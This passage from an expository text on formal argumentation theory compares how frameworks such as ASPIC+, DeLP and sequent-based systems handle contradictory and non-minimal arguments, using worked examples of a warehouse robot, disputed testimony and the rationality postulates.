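Ofer Arieli and Christian Strasser apply the same view to reasoning from a store of statements, which Besnard and Hunter also study. Their approach is called sequent-based argumentation. A sequent is a line in a formal proof stating that a conclusion follows from certain premises, and every sequent that a program can prove is an argument. *On Minimality and Consistency Tolerance in Logical Argumentation Frameworks* (Arieli and Strasser, 2020) gives a definition that works for many logics. An argument is a pair ⟨S, ψ⟩, where S is a finite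 set of statements and ψ follows from S. S may be contradictory, and it may contain statements that are not needed to derive ψ.

One advantage is that a program can build arguments with an ordinary proof system, which combines proofs into longer ones. As in DeLP, combining two arguments that meet the conditions can produce one that doesn't. For example, "a and b" is a minimal support for a, and b is a minimal support for b. Together they support "a and b", but the premise b is now superfluous because the other premise is already the conclusion. A program that enforces the conditions has to check them again after such steps, while a program without them only has to check that each step is valid.

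Arieli and Strasser also argue that real arguments do not always rest on minimal evidence, and that avoiding inconsistency can mean losing information. They use attack rules to deal with the arguments that Besnard and Hunter would exclude.

For contradictions, the rule is consistency undercut. If a set of statements is contradictory, logic alone tells us that they are not all true, so an argument for this needs no premises. For example, the following argument has an empty support:

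⟨∅, not (a and not-a)⟩

It attacks every argument whose support contains both a and not-a, including ⟨{a, not-a}, b⟩. No argument can attack it, because the attack rules do not apply to arguments without premises.

Arieli and Strasser prove that consistency undercut can replace the consistency condition in such a system. The grounded and preferred extensions are the same whether the system excludes contradictory arguments from the start or admits them and applies this rule. A contradictory argument cannot enter an extension, because the argument without premises attacks it and has no attackers. It also cannot keep other arguments out, because the argument without premises belongs to every complete extension and defends the other members against the contradictory argument.

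The proof depends on protecting arguments without premises from rebuttal. Suppose the robot's store contains a corrupted entry, "the aisle is open and the aisle is not open", and an unrelated entry, "the parcel is urgent". The corrupted entry entails anything, so it supports an argument that the parcel is not urgent. Consistency undercut would normally remove that argument. But if arguments without premises could be rebutted, the corrupted entry could rebut the argument that shows it to be contradictory, since it states what that argument denies. The grounded extension would then be empty, and the robot could not conclude that the parcel is urgent. Excluding contradictory arguments from the start would avoid this.

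Arieli and Strasser require only that superfluous premises give an argument no advantage, so minimality doesn't need a special attack rule. If one argument attacks another, a version of the attacker with fewer premises and the same conclusion must also attack the target, and adding premises to the target must not protect it. A rule that allows attacks on any premise meets both requirements, because an extra premise only adds another point to attack. Under these requirements, adding arguments with superfluous premises leaves the accepted conclusions unchanged.

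This answers the worry that a dislike of paprika could count as an objection to the claim that a retiring person must quit their job. The dislike defeats only the argument with the unnecessary premise, and the shorter argument still stands.

In some logics, a premise that the conclusion does not need can be useful. Logics of formal inconsistency allow a store to contain both a and not-a without entailing everything, unless the store also states that a is consistent. Arieli and Strasser consider an attack rule for these logics under which an attacking argument's support must include the assumption that its premises are consistent. An argument for a can then attack not-a if its support contains both a and "a is consistent". The attack would fail without the second premise, but a minimality condition would exclude the argument because that premise is not needed to derive a. Arieli and Strasser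 acknowledge that a minimal argument could make the same attack by concluding "a, and a is consistent", if the language has a word for "and".

Consistency undercut does not suit every logic either. The rule relies on arguments without premises, so it fails in the basic version of Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, where no conclusion follows without premises. Contradictory premises still entail everything in that logic, but requiring arguments to be consistent would rule them out. In Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, every set of ordinary statements can be true together, so there are no contradictory arguments for the rule to attack.

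Another difficulty is that even a store containing only the formula *a* yields infinitely many arguments, because "*a* or *b*", "*a* or *c*" and so on all follow from it. Besnard and Hunter's conditions do not prevent this, since they restrict only the premises. Arieli and Straßer's *Compactness and Preservation in Logical Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) studies how to describe such frameworks compactly, and how to convert one into another while preserving its basic logical characteristics.

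### Exposing contradictions in debate

Arieli and Strasser's proofs concern complete systems, in which every argument and every attack is already present. People and programs often have to argue before they can work out all the arguments and attacks. No one knows a method for checking consistency in propositional logic that is fast in every case, and in first-order logic no method can settle every case. Checking minimality is no easier, because it requires testing whether the conclusion still follows after each premise is removed.

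In 2016, Marcello D'Agostino and Sanjay Modgil proposed a version of classical argumentation for reasoners with such limits. They argue that reasoners should expose contradictions by exchanging arguments, as people do in real debates, and should not have to check for consistency before an argument counts, according to Modgil and Prakken.

An argument with contradictory premises is difficult to defeat if critics can use only premises they accept themselves. Suppose someone argues from q and not-q to the conclusion not-s, which attacks an unrelated argument for s. A critic could attack the premise not-q by asserting q, but someone else could then attack the critic by asserting not-q. If neither side is stronger, the grounded extension contains neither q nor not-q. It also excludes s, because no accepted argument defends s against the contradictory one.

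D'Agostino and Modgil solve this by dividing an argument's premises into two sets. An argument becomes a triple (Δ, Γ, α). Δ contains the premises that the speaker is committed to, Γ contains those that the speaker only supposes for the sake of argument, and α follows from the two sets together. The contradictory argument and the critic's reply then look like this:

```
argument:  ({q, not-q}, ∅, not-s)
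reply:     (∅, {q, not-q}, contradiction)
```

The critic supposes the other speaker's premises and shows that they cannot all be true. Since the critic is not committed to any premise, the reply contains nothing to attack. The reply defeats the contradictory argument and so defends s. It plays a similar role to consistency undercut, but the critic derives the contradiction directly from the other speaker's premises.

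According to Modgil and Prakken, D'Agostino and Modgil prove that, under certain conditions, the accepted conclusions in their account of classical logic with preferences are consistent and unaffected by unrelated contradictions. Modgil and Prakken leave extending this account to all of ASPIC+ to future research.

In practice, this approach depends on someone noticing the contradiction. For example, listeners who miss the contradiction in Besnard and Hunter's three statements about St-Malo won't know how to answer the argument for "I am the Pope", even though a reply exists. Requiring arguments to be consistent would exclude this argument in theory, but someone would still have to find the contradiction to apply the requirement.

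### What a reader can learn from one argument

Supporters of the two conditions can object that attack rules only postpone the filtering. Arieli and Strasser similarly say that a system needs rules for attacking contradictory arguments if it allows them, but can do without those rules if it excludes them. If both systems accept the same conclusions, those conclusions give no reason to prefer either system.

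But the choice matters to someone who reads a single argument. Suppose an engineer finds one in the robot's records. If the robot uses DeLP, the engineer knows that the argument's rules and the known facts do not together lead to a contradiction, and that the argument needs every defeasible rule in it. If the robot uses ASPIC+, the argument could be D. The engineer would know only that each step follows a rule, and would have to notice that D relies on both "passable" and "not passable", or look up the attacks on it.

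The engineer loses less if the records show only accepted arguments than if the robot records every argument as it builds it, including those it later rejects. In Arieli and Strasser's system with consistency undercut, no accepted argument has contradictory premises. An accepted argument may have superfluous premises, but then another accepted argument reaches the same conclusion without them, and the program could show that one instead.

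Even in DeLP, the robot may reject an argument that is consistent and minimal. The argument from the damp reading to "not passable" is both, but the robot rejects it once the log lists the sensor as faulty, provided the rule that replaces d5 in DeLP ranks above d3.

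## What happens to conclusions when arguments may contradict themselves

In Dung's method, an attack counts whether or not the attacker is acceptable, so a contradictory argument can keep other arguments from being accepted even if a program never accepts it. The robot's argument for reporting a map error was harmless only because its conclusion contradicted nothing. In classical logic, though, an argument with contradictory parts can reach any conclusion, including one that contradicts another argument.

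### The coffee and the forecast

Caminada (2017), in *Rationality Postulates*, illustrates the problem with a disagreement about a cup of coffee. John says the coffee contains sugar, and Mary says it does not. Separately, a weather forecaster predicts rain. The program is certain that all three said these things, and it treats each statement as a defeasible reason to believe what the speaker said. No argument is stronger than any other. The strict rules are all the valid inferences of classical logic, so the program can build these arguments, among others:

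| Argument | Form | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | fact | John says there is sugar |
| J2 | J1 ⇒ sugar | sugar |
| M1 | fact | Mary says there is no sugar |
| M2 | M1 ⇒ not sugar | not sugar |
| W1 | fact | the forecaster predicts rain |
| W2 | W1 ⇒ rain | rain |
| X | J2, M2 → not rain | not rain |

X uses the principle that a contradiction entails everything. X rebuts W2, whose last rule is defeasible, but W2 cannot rebut X, whose last rule is strict. J2 and M2 rebut each other, and because X contains both, each also attacks X.

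To compute the grounded extension, the program first collects the arguments that nothing attacks, which are J1, M1 and W1. It can add W2 only if one of these attacks X, but the only arguments in the table that attack X are J2 and M2, which are still in dispute. The computation therefore stops at the three facts. The program accepts that the forecaster predicted rain, but two people's unrelated disagreement about a cup of coffee prevents it from accepting that it will rain.

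The same two testimonies yield an argument against any other conclusion. A ranking of arguments can limit the damage. Under the weakest-link principle, X is only as strong as the less reliable witness, so its attack fails if the program trusts either witness less than the forecaster. But Grooters and Prakken (2016), in *Two Aspects of Relevance in Structured Argumentation*, point out that under other plausible rankings the attack succeeds. They also show that banning strict rules with contradictory conditions is not enough, because the program can take a detour:

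```
J3:  J2 → sugar or not rain
X′:  J3, M2 → not rain
```

Both steps are valid, and neither has contradictory conditions.

A program can make neither move if its strict rules concern only its own subject, such as "barrier down → not passable". This kind of contamination arises when the strict rules include general laws of logic, which apply to every statement in the language.

### Why preferred extensions are not enough

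Preferred extensions give the right answer in the coffee example. One contains J2 and the other contains M2. Both arguments attack X and so defend W2, the forecast, which therefore belongs to both extensions. A sceptical reasoner accepts that it will rain and takes no view on the sugar.

Pollock, who first identified the problem, thought he had avoided it in this way. His method of evaluating arguments later turned out to be equivalent to preferred semantics. In 2005 Martin Caminada showed that this approach fails if self-defeating arguments attack both sides of the dispute.

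His later review adds such arguments to the coffee example. John now also says that he is unreliable, and Mary says the same about herself. Let J4 be the argument that John is unreliable because he says so. If he is unreliable, his word is no reason to believe anything, so J4 undercuts J2. J4 also undercuts itself, because it relies on his word too. Mary's statement yields a similar argument, M4, which undercuts M2 and itself.

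J4 attacks itself, so no extension can contain it. No acceptable argument attacks J4, so nothing can defend J2 against it. For the same reason, nothing can defend M2 against M4. No extension therefore contains J2 or M2, and without them W2 has no defence against X. J4 and M4 also attack X, but they cannot defend W2 because no extension contains them. The only preferred extension consists of the five facts about who said what, so the forecast is again not among the conclusions.

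The floor sensor that displayed its own fault code produced the same kind of self-attack as witnesses who call themselves unreliable, so the witness example is less contrived than it may sound. Two such sensors with opposite readings could have the same effect as those witnesses on a robot that used classical logic for its strict rules.

### Four requirements on accepted conclusions

Dung's method doesn't use the content of arguments, so it cannot check whether the resulting conclusions make sense together. Caminada gives the example of a budget that covers any two of three products, but not all three. Such a method might accept three arguments, one for buying each product.

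In 2007 Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed requirements, known as rationality postulates, that the accepted conclusions should meet. Grooters and Prakken list four, which apply to every extension:

- **Closure under subarguments:** if the extension contains an argument, it also contains all its subarguments.
- **Closure under strict rules:** if the accepted conclusions include every condition of a strict rule, they also include its conclusion.
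- **Direct consistency:** the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- **Indirect consistency:** no contradiction appears even after the program applies the strict rules to the accepted conclusions as often as it can.

Closure under strict rules and direct consistency together guarantee indirect consistency. Closure under subarguments holds in ASPIC+ because any argument that defeats a subargument also defeats the argument containing it. Whatever defends the robot's argument for entering the aisle therefore also defends its argument that the aisle is passable.

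The other postulates can fail even when nothing is wrong with any single argument. In Caminada and Amgoud's best-known example, a man wears a ring and regularly goes to nightclubs. People who wear a ring are usually married, and people who regularly go to nightclubs are usually bachelors. By definition, a married person has a spouse and a bachelor does not.

```
R1:  ring                     N1:  nightclubs
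R2:  R1 ⇒ married             N2:  N1 ⇒ bachelor
R3:  R2 → spouse              N3:  N2 → not spouse
```

All six arguments are consistent, and none has a superfluous part. The program does not define "married" and "bachelor" as mutually exclusive, so the contradiction appears only between R3 and N3. Both end in strict rules, so in ASPIC+ neither can rebut the other, and there are no attacks. The program accepts all six arguments and concludes both that the man has a spouse and that he does not.

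Letting R3 and N3 rebut each other does not solve the problem. The grounded extension then excludes both but still contains R2 and N2. The program's conclusions would include both that the man is married and that he is a bachelor, but nothing about whether he has a spouse. These conclusions satisfy direct consistency but violate indirect consistency and closure under strict rules.

Requiring every argument to be consistent would not help either, since these arguments already are. DeLP instead detects the conflict through its definition of attack, under which two conclusions conflict if they lead to a contradiction when combined with the certain facts and strict rules. The arguments for "married" and "bachelor" therefore attack each other.

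### Running strict rules backwards

In ASPIC+, the usual repair is to add the contraposed version of each strict rule. If every married person has a spouse, then anyone without a spouse is not married. If no bachelor has a spouse, then anyone with a spouse is not a bachelor. The program can now extend both lines of argument:

```
R4:  R3 → not bachelor        N4:  N3 → not married
```

R4 rebuts N2, and N4 rebuts R2, because both targets end in defeasible rules. The grounded extension shrinks to the arguments about the ring and the nightclubs. In one of the two preferred extensions, the man is married, has a spouse and is not a bachelor, and in the other he is a bachelor, has no spouse and is not married. All four postulates hold in each extension. Caminada considers the new rules reasonable because the old ones already implied them.

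A strict rule with several conditions has several backward versions, called transpositions. For example, "a, b → c" becomes "not-c, b → not-a" and "a, not-c → not-b". Caminada's review uses the example of a tandem to show why they are needed. John, Mary and Suzy each want to ride it, and the program has a defeasible argument that each will. The tandem has two seats, so if any two ride, the third cannot. This gives three strict rules, each a transposition of the other two.

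Suppose the programmer writes only one of these rules, that Suzy does not ride if John and Mary do. In DeLP, no argument attacks the conclusion that John rides or that Mary rides, because neither conflicts with any other single conclusion. The arguments that Suzy rides and that she does not attack each other, and neither wins because they are equally strong. The program therefore accepts that John and Mary ride but not that Suzy does not, even though this follows strictly from the conclusions it accepts. García and colleagues warn of violations of this kind, and DeLP's requirement that each single argument be consistent does not prevent this one.

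With transpositions, we can prove consistency, and the ring example shows how. Suppose an extension contained R3 and N3. Starting from "spouse", we go back through the strict steps to the nearest conclusion of a defeasible rule, which is "married". Transposed rules lead from "not spouse" back along the same path to "not married", which gives us an argument that attacks R2. The extension must defend R2 by attacking this argument. But the argument's uncertain steps all come from R3 or N3, so the extension would have to attack one of its own members, which is impossible.

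Modgil and Prakken extend the result to systems that rank arguments, provided three conditions hold. The strict rules must be closed under transposition or a similar property called contraposition. The axioms must be consistent with one another under the strict rules. The ranking must be reasonable, which means, among other things, that adding strict steps to an argument does not change how it compares with others. In a conflict like the one over the tandem, a reasonable ranking also cannot place every argument above the combined argument against it, because then every attack would fail and all three people would ride.

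The result also depends on the ban on rebutting strict conclusions. Without the ban, John's argument in the tandem example could counterattack the argument that he does not ride, and Mary's and Suzy's could do the same. The three arguments would then form a preferred extension that puts three people on two seats. The grounded extension would avoid this, because it does not let arguments defend one another in a circle.

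Caminada uses a conversation to show a drawback of the ban on rebutting strict conclusions. John says that Bob will attend two conferences because both have accepted his papers. Mary replies that Bob's budget of £1,000 covers only one trip abroad. "Bob will attend both" follows strictly from the predictions that he will attend each one, so Mary may not rebut it. She has to claim instead that Bob will miss a particular conference because he will attend the other, although she doesn't know which he will choose. Caminada finds the ban acceptable when a single program computes the result from a fixed set of rules, but unnatural when people have to stand by what they say.

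Transposition does not get the forecast accepted, because classical logic already contains the transposition of every valid inference. The grounded extension in the coffee example already satisfies all four postulates. Its conclusions are consistent and include everything that strictly follows from them. The forecast is still not among them, although there was no real reason to doubt it.

For this reason, Caminada, Walter Carnielli and Paul Dunne added two postulates in 2012, non-interference and crash-resistance. They require that combining two bodies of information with no subject matter in common does not change the conclusions drawn from either. Borg and Straßer, in *Relevance in Structured Argumentation*, describe the underlying idea as robustness when irrelevant information is added.

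### Deleting contradictory arguments

Yining Wu and Mikołaj Podlaszewski address this by changing the definition of an argument to require that the conclusions of all its subarguments be jointly consistent in classical logic. X fails this test because it contains J2 and M2, and the detour X′ fails for the same reason. No argument against rain remains, so even the grounded extension contains the forecast, whether or not the witnesses call themselves unreliable.

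The variant of ASPIC+ that requires only that premises be consistent would exclude neither X nor the robot's argument for reporting a map error.

Wu and Podlaszewski prove that a version of ASPIC+ without preferences satisfies closure, consistency, non-interference and crash-resistance. The approach fails when preferences are added. Grooters and Prakken report counterexamples to the consistency postulates, and Cramer and Friese (2026), in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, describe a counterexample to closure under the last-link principle.

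An invented case shows how both can fail at once. A parcel has a red label, and an insurer's list of the fragile parcels it covers leaves this parcel out. The program has three defeasible rules, from weakest to strongest:

1. red label ⇒ fragile
2. missing from the list ⇒ not both fragile and insured
3. fragile ⇒ insured

Let F be the argument that the parcel is fragile, I the argument that it is insured, which builds on F, and L the argument from the list. The three conclusions cannot all be true. Classical logic turns any two of them into an argument against the third:

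| Combined argument | Target | Last defeasible rules | Result under last link |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, I → both fragile and insured | L | 1 and 3 | fails |
| F, L → not insured | I | 1 and 2 | fails |
| I, L → not fragile | F | 3 and 2 | succeeds |

A combined argument ends in a strict step that joins two branches, so it has two last defeasible rules. On a common version of the principle, the argument is only as strong as the weaker of these rules. The attacks on L and I fail because they rely on the rule about the label. The attack on F succeeds because the rules about insurance and the list both outrank the rule about the label.

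But I contains F, so the argument for "not fragile" also contains "fragile", and the program deletes that argument under Wu and Podlaszewski's requirement. F, I and L then have no successful attackers, and the program accepts that the parcel is fragile, that it is insured and that it is not both. It also accepts the combined argument for "both fragile and insured", which contradicts L. Closure fails too, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, and the program has deleted the arguments for those conclusions.

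If the program keeps the contradictory argument, that argument defeats F and therefore also I. The contradictory argument also defeats itself, because it contains F, so the program never accepts it. Its only effect is to stop the program from accepting three claims that cannot all be true.

### Restricting the strict steps

Another way to protect the forecast is to replace classical logic with a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. Grooters and Prakken tried two well-known logics of this kind, and both led to contradictory conclusions.

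The simpler failure occurs in Newton da Costa's system Cω. Like classical logic, Cω yields one argument for b and another for not-b from three uncertain premises: a, "a implies b" and "a implies not-b". Both arguments end in strict steps, so an opponent can attack only their premises. In classical logic, the opponent could do this by using the contradiction to infer the denial of one of the premises. Cω does not allow that inference, so neither argument has an attacker and the program accepts both.

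The other logic was Priest's Logic of Paradox, in which a statement can be both true and false. The counterexample, which Priest himself supplied, has four uncertain premises:

- a
- not-a or b
- not-a or c
- not-b or not-c

At least one of a, b and c must be both true and false for all four premises to hold, so the premises entail that a, b or c is contradictory. The Logic of Paradox also keeps every classical tautology, including the denial of that statement. Again there is an argument for each side, and no argument has the denial of a premise as its conclusion. Both logics stop contradictions from spreading, but they give up some of the backward reasoning that made the example of the ring consistent.

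Grooters and Prakken succeeded with a notion of consequence that Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970. A statement weakly follows from a set if it follows classically from some consistent part of that set. The consistent parts of {sugar, not sugar} are {sugar}, {not sugar} and the empty set. None of them entails "not rain", so the program cannot build X.

The detour X′ would still be possible, because each of its steps has consistent conditions. Grooters and Prakken therefore forbid chains of strict steps by letting a strict rule apply to facts and to the conclusions of defeasible rules, but not to the conclusion of another strict rule. This excludes X′, which applies a strict rule to J3, an argument that ends in a strict rule. The conclusion of an ordinary chain of classical steps from consistent conditions can still be reached, because a single classical inference can replace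 the whole chain.

They call the framework ASPIC★ and prove that it avoids trivialisation, their term for a contradiction spreading to arbitrary conclusions. They also prove closure under subarguments, closure under strict rules and consistency for complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions. The results on strict closure and consistency hold with preferences as long as the ranking is reasonable and the certain premises are consistent.

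Grooters and Prakken ban chains of strict rules, so they had to reword the postulate of closure under strict rules to cover only single steps. They also prove that the accepted conclusions are classically consistent and contain everything that weakly follows from them. Weak and classical consequence coincide for a consistent set, so the accepted conclusions are still closed under classical logic. They do not try to prove non-interference or crash-resistance, which they think capture a stronger idea than the one they study.

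Grooters and Prakken's restriction also handles the parcel example better than deletion does. It checks whether the conditions of each strict step are compatible. The argument for "not fragile" takes its last step from "insured" and "not both fragile and insured", which are compatible, so the argument stays and defeats F. Wu and Podlaszewski check the whole tree instead. X fails both checks, but only the whole-tree check also removes the needed argument for "not fragile".

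### Leaving the work to evaluation

Cramer and Friese add a record of which arguments support another through a strict rule to the information about attacks. When an argument is rejected, the arguments that support it can then be rejected too. In the example of the ring, R3 and N3 attack each other. If the program accepts R3, it rejects N3. N2 leads to N3 by a strict rule, so the program must also reject N2, and it no longer concludes that the man is a bachelor. When several arguments jointly support a rejected one and the program accepts all but one of them, it rejects the remaining one, provided that none of the accepted ones is weaker.

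Cramer and Friese report that their framework satisfies the postulates of closure, direct and indirect consistency, non-interference and crash-resistance under a version of preferred semantics. It allows undercuts and preferences, and it would let Mary object to Bob's travel plans without naming a conference. They believe it is the first framework in the ASPIC family to combine all of this. An earlier system by Jesse Heyninck and Christian Straßer met these postulates only for the grounded extension and did not allow undercuts.

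The result is recent, and proofs in this area can contain errors. Cramer and Friese found that a predecessor of their framework can violate closure, because one of its proofs overlooked strict rules without conditions. Their framework also requires a total ranking of arguments, so the program must be able to compare any two.

These results show that a program with classical strict rules needs some control over contradictions, but not that the control belongs in the definition of an argument. Arieli and Strasser obtained the same extensions whether they excluded contradictory arguments or attacked them, although their systems have no defeasible rules. Grooters and Prakken change the definition only to restrict strict steps, and the tree as a whole may still contain a contradiction. Of the approaches covered here, only the one that requires the whole tree to be consistent has known counterexamples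 when arguments differ in strength.

In *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic*, D'Agostino and Modgil object to such requirements for a different reason. They argue that the features that make existing accounts of classical argumentation satisfy the postulates also make those accounts unsuitable for modelling real debates.

The warehouse robot doesn't need these remedies against contamination as long as its strict rules concern only aisles, barriers and parcels. Its programmer still needs to add the transposed rules. If "barrier down → not passable" is strict, the robot should also have "passable → barrier not down". Otherwise, it may accept conclusions that its strict rules exclude.

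## What minimality removes and what it costs

Minimality seems the milder of the two conditions, because a superfluous premise seems untidy at worst, while a contradictory argument can block an unrelated weather forecast. People who require minimality use different versions of it, and an objection that defeats one version may not affect another.

### Four conditions under one name

In rule-based systems, "minimal" has at least four meanings:

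1. No unused parts. Every premise feeds a rule, and every rule contributes to the conclusion. ASPIC+ builds this in.
2. No droppable parts. If we remove any premise or rule from the argument and keep the rest, the conclusion no longer follows. *Two forms of minimality in aspic+*, by Zimi Li, Andrea Cohen and Simon Parsons, offers this as an optional addition to ASPIC+.
3. Minimal defeasible rules. No smaller set of defeasible rules yields the conclusion when combined with all the known facts and strict rules. This is DeLP's condition.
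4. Minimal strict steps. A strict step may not use a set of conditions if a strict rule reaches the same conclusion from only some of them. Grooters and Prakken impose this and ask nothing similar of defeasible steps.

An argument with no unused parts can still have parts that could be dropped. ASPIC+ prevents simple padding. If one rule derives r from p and q, and another derives r from t and u, an argument cannot cite both rules to support a single use of r, because the definition supplies exactly one subargument for each condition. But an argument may need r in two places, or may derive r and later derive it again. Each occurrence of r has its own subargument, and these can differ.

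### Circular and redundant arguments

One example in *Two forms of minimality in aspic+* has the facts p, q and r and three rules. The paper lets the rules be strict or defeasible, and we can take them as defeasible:

- p, q ⇒ s
- s ⇒ q
- q, r ⇒ t

A program can build two arguments for t:

```
     circular                 direct

        t                        t
    ┌───┴───┐                ┌───┴───┐
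    q       r                q       r
    │
    s
 ┌──┴──┐
 p     q
```

The circular argument starts from q, derives s, and uses s to get back to q. It uses all three premises and all three rules, so ASPIC+ accepts it. The direct argument does not use p or the first two rules.

The paper calls an argument circular if one of its subarguments has the same conclusion as another subargument inside it. This is broader than the usual definition, in which an argument is circular when it assumes its own conclusion. For example, an argument that derives r from p and q, then s from r, t from s, and r again from t is circular by the paper's definition, even though r is not a premise.

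ASPIC+ lets a program go round a loop of rules any number of times. With the fact a and the rules a ⇒ c, c ⇒ b and b ⇒ a, each trip gives a new argument. All these arguments have the same premise, the same three rules and the same conclusion, so a list of those parts would not show which argument the program had built. The paper proves that when an argument has no droppable parts, its premises, rules and conclusion determine the whole tree.

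A redundant argument repeats a conclusion without going in a circle. In the paper's example, the facts are p and q, and the rules are p ⇒ r, q ⇒ r, r ⇒ s, and r, s ⇒ t. To give the letters a meaning, let p be a map that shows the aisle clear and q a camera that shows it clear. Let r be "passable", s "the aisle offers a short route" and t "enter". One possible argument is this:

```
          t
     ┌────┴────┐
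     r         s
     │         │
     q         r
               │
               p
```

The left branch gets "passable" from the camera, and the right branch gets it from the map. Either source could have served both branches.

Using two independent sources makes this argument more fragile, although a second source normally makes a claim safer. The argument needs both its left branch, which relies on the camera, and its right branch, which relies on the map, so an error in either source breaks it. Each trimmed argument uses only one source and still holds if the other is wrong. The robot therefore loses no protection by discarding the redundant argument, as long as it keeps both trimmed ones.

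*Two forms of minimality in aspic+* proves that an argument has no parts that can be removed exactly when no two distinct subarguments share a conclusion. The paper calls such arguments regular. A regular argument has no removable parts because each rule is the only source of its conclusion, so removing any rule breaks the chain.

For the other direction, suppose two subarguments share a conclusion. If they end in the same rule, they must differ lower down, so we can move down until we reach a statement x that the tree derives by two different last steps. The shortest subargument for x cannot use the last rule of one that ends differently, because it would then contain a still shorter subargument for x. We can therefore remove that rule, and x will still be available wherever the argument needs it.

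This makes the condition easy to check by eye. The robot's original argument for entering has four subarguments with four different conclusions, so no part of it can be dropped.

### Where the conditions disagree

The same paper gives a case that passes this test but fails DeLP's. The facts are b and d, and the rules are d ⇒ b, b ⇒ c, and b, c ⇒ a. One argument for a starts from d alone and derives b, then c, then a. No conclusion appears twice with different support, so nothing can be dropped. But b is also a fact, so in DeLP the last two rules are enough to derive a. The set of all three rules is not minimal, so DeLP does not count it as an argument.

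The test for droppable parts uses only the premises already in the argument, while DeLP's test makes every known fact available to every argument.

DeLP can also be the more lenient of the two. Suppose the rules from the map and the camera to "passable" were strict. The tree that uses both sources would still have parts that could be dropped, but DeLP would record only the two defeasible rules, r ⇒ s and r, s ⇒ t, which form a minimal set. A single DeLP argument can therefore correspond to several trees, some with unnecessary facts or strict rules. To match the two systems, García and colleagues have to make assumptions about the minimality and consistency of ASPIC+ arguments. Under those assumptions, and with DeLP changed to use the grounded extension, they prove that both systems justify the same conclusions.

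*Two forms of minimality in aspic+* suggests that its condition is equivalent to Besnard and Hunter's if we count an argument's rules as part of its support. This is less convincing when the strict rules include all of classical logic. A valid inference stays valid when we add a condition, so alongside "retiring → must quit" the program also has "retiring, likes paprika → must quit". Nothing can be dropped from an argument that uses the longer rule, because that rule cannot apply without "likes paprika". Besnard and Hunter's condition would still reject the argument, and so would Grooters and Prakken's condition on strict steps.

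| Argument | No unused parts | No droppable parts | Minimal defeasible rules | Minimal strict steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t from q, by way of s and q again | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| enter, with "passable" from both map and camera | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| a from d, although b is a fact | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| must quit, by the strict rule that mentions paprika | passes | passes | passes | fails |

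All the rules in the first three rows are defeasible. The last argument passes DeLP's test trivially, because it has no defeasible rules to remove.

### When an extra premise makes an argument stronger

Grooters and Prakken object to applying classical minimality to defeasible rules. "Observations are usually correct" is a reasonable rule. "Observations done in ideal circumstances are usually correct" is a stronger one, but it needs an extra premise about the circumstances. If arguments had to use as few premises as possible, the system would keep the weaker argument and exclude the stronger one.

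The loss can change a decision. The following case has the structure of their formal example, with invented content. A worker reports that an aisle is clear, and the aisle is floodlit. Both facts are certain, and the robot has three defeasible rules:

- e1: reported clear ⇒ passable
- e2: reported clear, floodlit ⇒ passable
- e3: floodlit ⇒ not passable

Good light makes the report more reliable, but floodlights usually mean that repairs are under way. Suppose the robot prefers the more specific argument. The argument from e2 uses both the report and the floodlights, so it beats the argument from e3. The argument from e1 doesn't use the floodlights, so it neither beats e3's argument nor loses to it. With all three arguments available, the robot accepts that the aisle is passable.

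Now suppose the robot must use the smallest set of premises that yields a conclusion. The report alone yields "passable" by e1, so the robot has to discard the argument from e2. The two remaining arguments are deadlocked. The grounded extension contains only the two facts, so the robot can no longer conclude whether it can pass.

This is a good objection, but it doesn't affect any of the four conditions. The argument from e2 can't drop either of its premises, because e2 needs both to apply. DeLP also accepts the argument, since {e2} does not contain {e1}, and DeLP's preference for specificity then gives the right answer. The condition on strict steps doesn't apply to e2.

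The objection refutes a fifth condition, which compares premises across all the rules in the system, but not minimality within a fixed set of rules. The fifth condition excludes an argument if fewer premises yield the same conclusion by any rule, even a weaker one. Copying Besnard and Hunter's definition into a system with defeasible rules would produce this condition. It is harmless in classical logic, where every valid inference guarantees its conclusion and so no inference is weaker than another.

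Grooters and Prakken add that the longer rule might be strict while the shorter one is defeasible. A system should not give up a strict rule's guarantee just to use one fewer premise. DeLP also handles this case correctly. If e2 were strict, "passable" would follow without any defeasible rule, so the empty set would be the minimal argument and minimality would remove {e1}.

DeLP's version of minimality is safe partly because its facts are certain. Suppose that in the earlier case, where b was both a fact and derivable from d, b is only a rumour and d is a reliable reading. A system that rejected the argument through d because b was already recorded would keep only the weaker argument. DeLP avoids this by writing the rumour as a defeasible rule without conditions. Neither argument's set of rules then contains the other's, so minimality removes neither argument, and the robot can compare their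 strength.

### Whether trimming changes the conclusions

Trimming strict steps removes arguments with unnecessary conditions, just as requiring minimal supports does in classical logic. Grooters and Prakken give an example in which six premises yield 16 one-step classical arguments for "p and q", and 15 of them have such conditions.

They prove that excluding such arguments leaves the conclusions unchanged under complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics. The proof compares each argument with its trimmed version, in which every strict step uses only a minimal set of conditions:

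1. A trimmed argument has the same conclusion as the original, so it can attack whatever the original attacks.
2. A padded argument keeps every point at which an opponent could attack the trimmed one, and may add others.
3. If A defeats B, therefore, every trimmed version of A defeats every padded version of B.
4. It follows that an extension containing an argument also contains its trimmed versions, which have the same conclusion.

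The third step requires the program to rank arguments so that padding a strict step never makes an argument stronger and trimming one never makes it weaker. Grooters and Prakken call such a ranking tolerable. The "reasonable" rankings that guarantee consistent conclusions are not always tolerable. Suppose p and r are both certain, and the strict rules are p → q and p, r → q. A reasonable ranking could place the argument with the longer rule above the other, but a tolerable one could not, because p already guarantees q without r.

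The proof covers ASPIC★, their framework without chains of strict steps, but holds whichever strict rules the user chooses. They say the proofs for ASPIC+ would be entirely similar. Dung, Paolo Mancarella and Francesca Toni had already reached a comparable result for assumption-based argumentation in 2010.

Circular arguments are another matter, because banning them can change what a program accepts. Grooters and Prakken give an example with no facts and three defeasible rules, listed here from weakest to strongest:

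1. ⇒ p
2. ⇒ not-p
3. p ⇒ p

The first rule gives a weak argument for p, which loses to the argument for not-p. But the program can extend the weak argument with the third rule to conclude p again, which makes a circular argument. Under the last-link principle, only the last rule determines an argument's strength, so the circular argument is strong enough to defeat the argument for not-p. The argument for not-p also defeats the circular one at its weak first step. The grounded extension contains none of the three. If the program bans circular arguments, it accepts not-p.

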